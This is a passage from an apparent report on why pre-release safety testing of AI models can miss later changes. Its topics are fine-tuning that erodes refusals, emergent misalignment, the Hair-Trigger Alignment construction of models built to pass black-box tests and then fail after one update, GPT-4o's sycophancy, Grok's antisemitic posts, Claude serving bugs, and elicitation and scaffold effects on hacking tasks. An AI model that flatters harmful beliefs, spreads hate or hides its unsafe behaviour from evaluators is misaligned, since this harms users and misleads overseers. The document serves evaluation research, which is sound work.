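Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, examined how far such automatic judgments can be trusted. They fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions each in English, Korean and Chinese. They preregistered their main hypotheses and repeated the training with three seeds. Before and after fine-tuning, the model answered 291 harmful prompts in each language, and an automatic classifier flagged unsafe answers.

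| Measurement | Korean | English |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts with flagged answers, before fine-tuning | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Change after fine-tuning | +12.7 points | +0.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| Change in flagged answers to harmless prompts | +5.5 points | +3.7 points |

A company that repeated its safety test only in English would have found no significant rise in unsafe answers, even though the rate in Korean more than tripled. The Korean rate still rose to about 18% when the training data contained only English and Chinese examples.

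Part of the measured increase in unsafe answers came from the classifier. It also flagged more answers to harmless prompts after fine-tuning, which suggests that it was responding to the answers' new style as well as their content. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team read answers without knowing which model had written them. All three found more unsafe answers after fine-tuning, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers also read answers this way and did not detect a significant rise. Fine-tuning probably did make the model less safe, but by less than the headline figure.

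Nikkumbh and colleagues also checked whether any change to the weights would have had the same effect. They made two random updates, each as large as the real one in every part of the network that fine-tuning had changed. These moved the Korean rate by +0.3 and −0.3 points, while the real update in the same run moved it by +14.1. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and a developer cannot assume an update is safe just because it changes the weights only a little.

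Repairs are possible but have drawbacks. Nikkumbh and colleagues mixed five copies of 47 refusals by the original model into the training data. This reduced the rise in Korean more than a method that adjusts each training step did, but the model then refused more harmless requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Customers may also train a model on flawed data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became misaligned on many unrelated questions. They called this effect, which is broader than weaker refusals, emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 40.7%.

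Results from later experiments differ on how reliably this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across seeds. The effect was concentrated in the largest models, which is concerning because customers of the leading companies fine-tune even larger ones.

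*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor features of the training data. At first, a handful of good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this apparent cure came from a difference in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again, then aligned, then misaligned, so anyone who stopped testing after the first cure would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

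Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the measured amount of misalignment can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the usual score does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore compares each fine-tuned model with its original version and with a matched model given harmless training. This design is also good for customers' tests because it separates the effect of the flawed data from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

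A customer is unlikely to notice the problem from the training itself. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to find versions that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. However, they could use a model's internal activations before fine-tuning to predict which evaluation questions it would later answer badly. Such predictions might eventually help testers choose which questions to ask, but the damage was uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss it.

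Remedies for misalignment can make it harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites research by Dubiński and colleagues on three remedies that developers use. All three reduced misalignment, but what remained appeared only after particular cues in the prompt, some of them harmless. A retest without those cues would miss the remaining misalignment.

### The argument of *Hair-Trigger Alignment*

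All these experiments found damage by testing the model again after training. It would be cheaper to test the original model so thoroughly that nobody had to repeat the work after a small update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no black-box test can provide such a guarantee. (A black-box test examines only what goes into a model and what comes out.)

They start with a list of forbidden answers, such as instructions for making a bomb. A model is aligned in the static sense if it gives none of them. It is robust to an update if it still gives none after one step of training on a given dataset. A training step changes the weights from θ to θ − α∇L, where L is the model's error on the data, ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and α is the step size. The argument then runs as follows:

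1. Different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Take two successive layers that compute f(x) = W_2 W_1 x. Multiply W_1 by any invertible matrix A, and multiply W_2 by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so every input gives the same output as before.
2. A black-box test gives identical results for the two networks, however many questions the tester asks.
3. A training step depends on the individual weights as well as on the outputs. The same step on the same data can therefore change the two networks differently.
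4. A large network has so many spare weights that someone can choose A to make the step produce a particular forbidden answer. This works even if the training data is harmless and has nothing to do with that answer.
5. For an aligned model, there can thus be a twin that passes every black-box test and fails after one step. Passing the tests cannot show which of the two a tester has.

A numerical example illustrates the third step. One network has the weights 1 and 1, and the other has 10 and 0.1, so both multiply their input by 1. One training step of size 0.1 toward a higher output for the input 1 raises each weight by 0.1 times the other weight in the same network. The first network's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. The second network's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises to about 11.

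Bakman and colleagues also prove that the number of forbidden answers that can be hidden in a network this way may grow in proportion to its spare weights. The proof shows that fragile twins exist, but not that ordinary training ever produces one.

The researchers had to deliberately train language models to be fragile. They rewarded Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B for refusing harmful requests with their current weights and, at the same time, for complying after a simulated training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of safe responses to AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, before and after a single real training step on various kinds of harmless data.

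| Model | Before | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

Before the step, the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary one. But the collapse depended on conditions that the researchers controlled. A step on math problems, which differ greatly from Alpaca, did little damage. When the researchers prepared models for a step one-tenth as large, the method failed, and the fragile Llama gave unsafe answers to almost half the AdvBench requests even before the step.

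Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such models commonly arise in normal training. They acknowledge that their fragile models are not identical to safe ones, so a sufficiently broad test might expose them. They reply that whoever trains the model could add the questions from any fixed test to the examples the model must answer safely. That works only if the trainer knows the questions, which is another reason to keep some tests private.

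The table's rows for ordinary models may be the most useful guide to ordinary updates. One harmless training step barely changed Llama and reduced Mistral's score by at most seven points. Real fine-tuning takes many more steps. Fraser and colleagues trained for about 1,140 steps, in five passes through the data, and this weakened refusals although nobody had designed the models to be fragile. An honest developer therefore has more reason to worry about accumulated damage from routine training than about a sudden collapse. The risk that a model was designed to collapse after one step matters most to a company that downloads weights from a supplier it has no reason to trust.

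The proof applies only to tests of the weights before an update. The same black-box tests are still as effective when run on the updated weights. Someone with access to the weights can also make several likely updates in advance and test each result, but these updates need to resemble the planned ones. The fragile Llama would have passed this check if the trial updates had used math problems, but failed if they had used Dolly.

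## Updates to a model already in use

A developer can rerun its safety tests after changing a model, but it first has to decide that the change is big enough to need them. Users of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, often don't know that it has changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year to May 2025. Each involved new post-training, but the model was still called GPT-4o.

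A developer can change more than the weights while keeping a product's name. It can also rewrite the system prompt, add a memory feature that gives the model facts from a user's earlier conversations, or change the serving software. Serving software sends each request to a server, runs the weights on its chips and picks each word from the probabilities the model computes. It is hard to place in the formula for the failure rate, because a fault in it can make a model behave as if θ had changed when the stored weights are the same.

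Memory makes testing harder because the model effectively differs from user to user. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI would need to invent test users who span the whole range of normal use, which is almost impossible. OpenAI can learn little from a test account with an empty history about how ChatGPT will behave with someone who has confided in it for a year.

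### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected examples that users had reported. In one, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. These reports don't establish how common such answers were.

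The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI often tests such changes separately before combining them into one model, which it then evaluates again. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

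A made-up example shows how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training favors the answer with the higher weighted total. Two separate changes each shift 0.1 of the weight from the primary signal to user feedback.

| Version | Weight on user feedback | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
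|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| With either change alone | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| With both changes | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Testing either change alone would show that training still favors honesty, though by a smaller margin. Only a test that measures flattery in the model with both changes could reveal the reversal.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. However, none of the company's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages such behavior. Staff had discussed the risk for some time. Other OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could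 block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because one of its measures was the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are good for people. OpenAI acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect the problem.

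The remaining evidence came from expert testers. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Others said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of these impressions, but launched it because users in the A/B test had responded well.

That decision was the premature closure, because the company relied on the good scores even though the testers had noticed something the scores did not explain. The lack of a sycophancy test was a gap of the kind every evaluation has. The company could have postponed the launch, asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and written a quick test based on those.

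Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had about a hundred or more signals to check, most of them positive, and notes that slightly odd models are common. Researchers naturally trust a measurement over a gut feeling. This defense is reasonable, especially since OpenAI has not reported how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens often, letting testers veto a launch would block many good updates. But a few more days of investigation is a much smaller demand than a veto, and users would have lost little from a short delay, since OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle.

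After two days of monitoring the launch, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. Late on Sunday, April 27, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was itself an untried change to a product that, by OpenAI's estimate, 500 million people used each week. It was probably still the right choice, because the alternative was to leave the sycophantic version as it was until the rollback.

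OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and a bad personality can block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of the problem is a rough measurement or a tester's judgment. The company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It said it would give more weight to people's use of ChatGPT for personal advice.

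The new rule would have changed the April decision only if someone had been willing to invoke it. It sets no limit on how much sycophancy is acceptable, so it is not yet a stopping rule. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

### Grok's instructions in July 2025

New weights caused most of the trouble with GPT-4o, but xAI blamed instructions alone for the behavior of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI changed some code that gave Grok its instructions, which unexpectedly brought back old instructions the company had meant to retire. Over the next 16 hours, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called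 itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without any prompting. xAI then temporarily disabled it.

xAI used ablation, removing parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered, and traced the cause to three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these instructions led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

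The second and third instructions look harmless. Testing Grok on friendly or neutral posts would probably have revealed nothing wrong, because matching the tone of a friendly post produces a friendly reply. The instructions were dangerous when combined with hateful threads, so a useful test would have had to include some. xAI finished its ablations and published the results by the Friday of the same week, so a similar check before an instruction goes live would take days at most.

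Other accounts emphasize other causes. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* calls xAI's explanation "a flimsy excuse" and traces the episode to Musk's efforts to build his political views into the model. It adds that the revised instructions still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because they can read the published instructions but can't run the July 7 version with and without each line.

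Grok's instructions had caused trouble before. In February 2025, users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that in May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. If one person can change a live product's instructions without review, the company can't reliably know which version its safety tests apply to.

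Publishing the instructions helped in February, when xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. It would have helped less in July if, as xAI said, old instructions were accidentally added through another piece of code.

A week after the July posts, xAI reported a further problem (quoted in Willison, 2025). When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and sometimes found the viral "MechaHitler" meme, which came from Grok's own earlier failure. When they asked for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts again. The surname problem illustrates how a model that searches the web can start giving worse answers without any update, because the web has changed.

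### Faults in the serving software

Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually found three bugs, none of them in the weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's postmortem, and Learn Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial paraphrase, gives more technical detail.

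The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers caused more requests to go to the wrong ones, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

The second bug, on August 25, was a faulty setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

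The third bug came from an error in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. To save time, the serving software used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens. Under certain conditions, this method returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the error. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the problem it was meant to address. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running.

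Anthropic's tests missed the decline in Claude's performance for weeks. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred.

An average score can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 90% correctly. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, or about eight questions, and the model gets all eight wrong, its score falls by only about 0.7 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 0.95 points. If the fault affected 16% of requests and spoiled one in five of those answers, the score would fall by about 2.9 points, which is large enough to notice. But the test can detect the fault only if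 it runs on the same servers that users reach, while the fault is occurring.

The percentage of affected requests also understates how widespread the first bug was. According to Learn Anthropic, about 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Once a message was misrouted, later ones were likely to go to the same server, so some users had a much worse experience than the average suggests.

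Anthropic described these bugs as problems of quality, not safety, but such bugs may also affect safety. A refusal is a series of tokens, so software that drops the most probable token could, in principle, drop the token that begins a refusal. Safety results from a working server are therefore not enough to show how a model behaves on a faulty one.

On September 9, Anthropic reported two bugs in *Model output quality* (2025) and described both as resolved, but it continued to investigate. Three days later it added that the second bug had also affected an older model, Opus 3. By September 17 it had published an account of all three bugs, the last of which it would have missed if it had stopped investigating after the first two.

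Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve its users. InfoQ quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software directly. His criticism is reasonable, because a unit test for the third bug would compare the approximate method with an exact calculation on the same probabilities. The test would fail if a single top token were missing, an error that might barely change a benchmark score.

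### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic published a second account of this kind, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on April 23, 2026. It traces a new round of complaints to three changes in Anthropic's products. This time neither the weights nor the serving software was at fault.

| Start | Change | Time in use | Findings before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default, so that the model thought for less time | 34 days | Slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks |
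| March 26 | Deletion of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour or more; because of a bug, this happened again at every later turn | 15 days | No problem in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff |
| April 16 | A system prompt line limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | 4 days | No loss in several weeks of internal testing |

The first change was a misjudgment about what users wanted, since the tests had correctly predicted slightly worse results.

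The second is a clear case of testing something other than the release version. Anthropic's staff often used builds for testing new features, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One experiment hid the bug in most sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Meanwhile, Claude kept working on users' code with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier decisions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

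The third change comes closest to premature closure. After several weeks of testing without a bad result, Anthropic felt confident and released the new system prompt line. It later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Running the original tests for more weeks would not have revealed the loss, because they did not measure it.

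The problems did not affect programmers who used Claude directly through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. An outside group that tested Opus 4.6 through the API in late March would have found nothing wrong, while many Claude Code users did run into problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some canceled their subscriptions and that cybersecurity professionals warned of dangerously poor code. According to The Decoder, apparent declines in a model often turn out to come from the surrounding tools or infrastructure.

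Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more of its staff use the exact public version. It will also gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable, with "soak periods" to watch for problems before going further. These measures suit the failures it found. With a gradual rollout, the verbosity line would still have done some harm, but fewer people would have been using it when the 3% drop was discovered.

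### Measuring unannounced changes

All these accounts come from the companies, which know what they changed. Outsiders have to infer changes from the model's answers. The best-known attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of the programs GPT-4 wrote that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

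Critics, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that this partly measured formatting. The later version tended to put marks around its code to display it neatly, and the test counted the result as a failure even if the code was correct. The drop therefore does not show that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer. But a company whose software ran the answers automatically would still have had a broken product, so behavioral drift can do damage even when a model is as capable as before.

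In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) wrote 25 programming prompts and ran each three to five times on seven Claude models, by hand, in the ordinary web interface. Most of their comparisons are between models with different names, such as Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, so they provide little evidence about silent changes. Database and login functions were fairly stable across models, but the models often made mistakes on tasks that required a strict data format. For example, Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python.

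Only one observation suggests an unannounced change. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, while Sonnet 4.5 gave stable results on both days. Chishti and colleagues suspect an infrastructure change but acknowledge that normal randomness can also alter results. Randomness is at least as likely an explanation. If a model passes each of 25 prompts 90% of the time and someone runs each prompt once a day, about two will pass on the first day and fail on the second even if nothing has changed.

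The more useful part of the paper is its proposal for companies that build products on someone else's model. They would write down in advance what the model must do, group their tests by type of risk, and check each group separately before adopting an update. In one example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, and security checks must find no violations.

A requirement of zero violations means little without enough runs. Five clean runs are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. Chishti and colleagues agree that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that nobody yet knows how many runs are enough.

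Their plan also assumes that the customer decides when to adopt an update. This is true when a provider releases a model under a new name and keeps the old one available. When the provider changes a hosted model without notice, the customer's tests can only detect the change afterwards, and the customer then has to adjust its prompts or switch to another model. Even a well-designed test cannot show whether a difference in behavior came from new weights, a different safety policy, a server fault or chance. The provider can usually find out if it keeps a dated record of every change and takes complaints seriously before its own tests confirm them.

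## New tools, agent software and larger computing budgets

A model can become more capable even if nobody changes its weights. People can write better instructions, connect it to tools such as a web browser, let it work for longer, run it many times or divide a job among several copies. In the formula for the failure rate, most of these changes affect s, the system prompt and the scaffold. Developers make some of these changes, but so do customers, hobbyists and attackers, who don't have to tell anyone.

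If testers used a weaker setup than people use later, their results underestimate what the model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, calls this shortfall the "elicitation gap". It cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agent tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between versions of a model.

### Gains without retraining

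Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results for many techniques and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. A technique that lets a model match one trained with five times as much compute has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques scored above 5, and some above 20. Any fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

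| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on some tests | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Agent software that plans, remembers and learns from mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as high |
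| Separate checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |

These are rough estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that researchers tend to report the tests where their technique does best. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1,200,000 on a math test, and they concede that some such figures seem implausibly high. Developers have also built many of these techniques into their products since 2023, so nobody can get the same gains from them again.

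The cost comparison has proved more accurate. Many people can afford to improve a leading model after its release, even though few organizations can afford to train one, and the developer can't predict who will find the next technique for improving it.

### Repeated attempts

The simplest technique is to try again. If attempts are independent, the formula for the chance of catching a rare failure also gives the chance of at least one success. With a 5% chance per attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Testers who ran each task once would report a success rate of 5%, even though an attacker who tried each task 20 times could expect to succeed on most of them.

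Real attempts are rarely independent, partly because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but 20 attempts at each task solve 88% of the easier half and none of the harder half, or 44% overall. If the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the others, 20 attempts solve no more tasks than one attempt.

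*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes other limits on how much extra attempts help. A model may keep repeating the same mistake. The target may also change after a failure, as when a website locks an account after several wrong passwords. Extra attempts also help only if someone can tell which one worked. This is usually easy in hacking, where an attacker either gets in or doesn't, but much harder for something like a research plan.

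Wei and colleagues measured how much an attacker could gain from a small computing budget, using an open model with 32 billion parameters and 36 exercises from a hacking competition for high school students. With eight hours of computing on one high-end chip and no outside help, they raised the model's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting level. Extra attempts and longer runs both helped, with diminishing returns. Results on school exercises are weak evidence about serious attacks, but almost anyone can afford that much computing.

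### Tests that run out of budget

An agent uses tokens whenever it reads, reasons or acts, so testers usually limit the tokens or steps in each run to control costs. These limits mattered little when models got stuck early. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that they had begun to matter for hacking tasks. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and its partner, the security company Irregular, allowed 1,000 steps.

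Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and that results might differ for other kinds of task.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied other kinds of task. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI data from two hacking tests, for a total of 12 models. Each run had a large budget, and the model could submit an answer, continue reasoning and submit another. In half the runs on the five benchmarks, it received feedback on whether each answer was right. The table gives the average gain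 over results at the highest budget testers normally use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
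| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A fixed budget doesn't always give a misleading score. Testers already use large budgets for software tasks, and on HealthBench even a very large budget hardly raised the score. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath result is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 problems, so each one can change the score by about eight points.

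A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. This scoring would overstate what the model can do for an ordinary user who can't tell which answer to trust, but it is more realistic for an attacker who can try each answer.

Test results also depend on how testers divide a computing budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget for one long run among ten shorter runs, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the share rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse than in a single long run. Testers who try only one of these arrangements may miss part of a model's ability.

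A later summary, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The table shows much smaller gains because it starts from the much larger budgets that some testers already use.

AISI also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. It measured the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human expert work, that a model completes four times out of five. For the leading models on hacking tasks, this horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Tests with small budgets can therefore underestimate how capable models are and how fast they are improving.

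The 14-hour figure is shaky. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that the longest task in this collection takes an expert 12 hours and that only six take eight hours or more. AISI normally keeps the 2.5-million-token limit because recent models otherwise succeed too often to calculate a horizon. But a separate test supports the basic finding. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

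Agents may also stop before they use up their budget. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested the open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 21 tasks that measure how far an agent can exploit known software flaws. It scored 32.4% when each run ended as soon as the agent stopped by itself. With the same weights, it scored 67.0% when software kept it working for up to 2,000 steps and better managed its growing record of the work.

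GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on these tasks in earlier tests limited to 300 steps, so the two models were not tested under the same conditions. Progress also slowed as the runs went on. Still, an agent giving up is poor evidence that it has reached its limit, and a test that stops at that point ends too early.

### One model in different scaffolds

Changing the scaffold (or "harness") can make a large difference to a model's score too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. On another leaderboard, results for a single model differed by up to 48 points.

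*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) made a more controlled comparison, using five models and 139 questions for general-purpose assistants. One scaffold was a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third wrote a complete plan before acting. The largest gap between scaffolds was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

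Starace predicted before collecting the data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, the three-role scaffold beat the simple loop for Anthropic's models but not for those from Google and OpenAI. But the simple loop had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so the scaffold's structure may not explain the whole difference.

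Some reported gaps between scaffolds may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used programming scaffolds, then repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same setup. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were within five points, but one scaffold, OpenCode, trailed its rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model and led one rival by 14 points with another model.

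Liu and Han also found that a tool can raise a score without making a model better at the job. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published solution in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off the access.

In other comparisons, good scaffolds mostly perform similarly on average. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and neither did significantly better than in METR's own, simpler scaffolds. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its result, which suggests that AISI's findings on hacking don't apply to all software work. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates that, across many benchmarks, the choice of model affects scores 5.2 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

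Testers who already have a good scaffold therefore have little reason to expect another good one to change the average score much. But *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score, and recommends testing each model in several scaffolds. This is sensible for safety testing, because a single newly solved task may be a dangerous one.

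Scaffolds can change safety scores as well as ability. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models four safety tests, both directly and through three scaffolds. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 points. The third, which splits a question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. This was partly because the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the drop may be due more to the tests than to the models.

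Even so, the average combined large changes in opposite directions. On questions about sycophancy, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that testers need to examine each configuration separately, and these two results support that conclusion.

### OpenAI's long-running model

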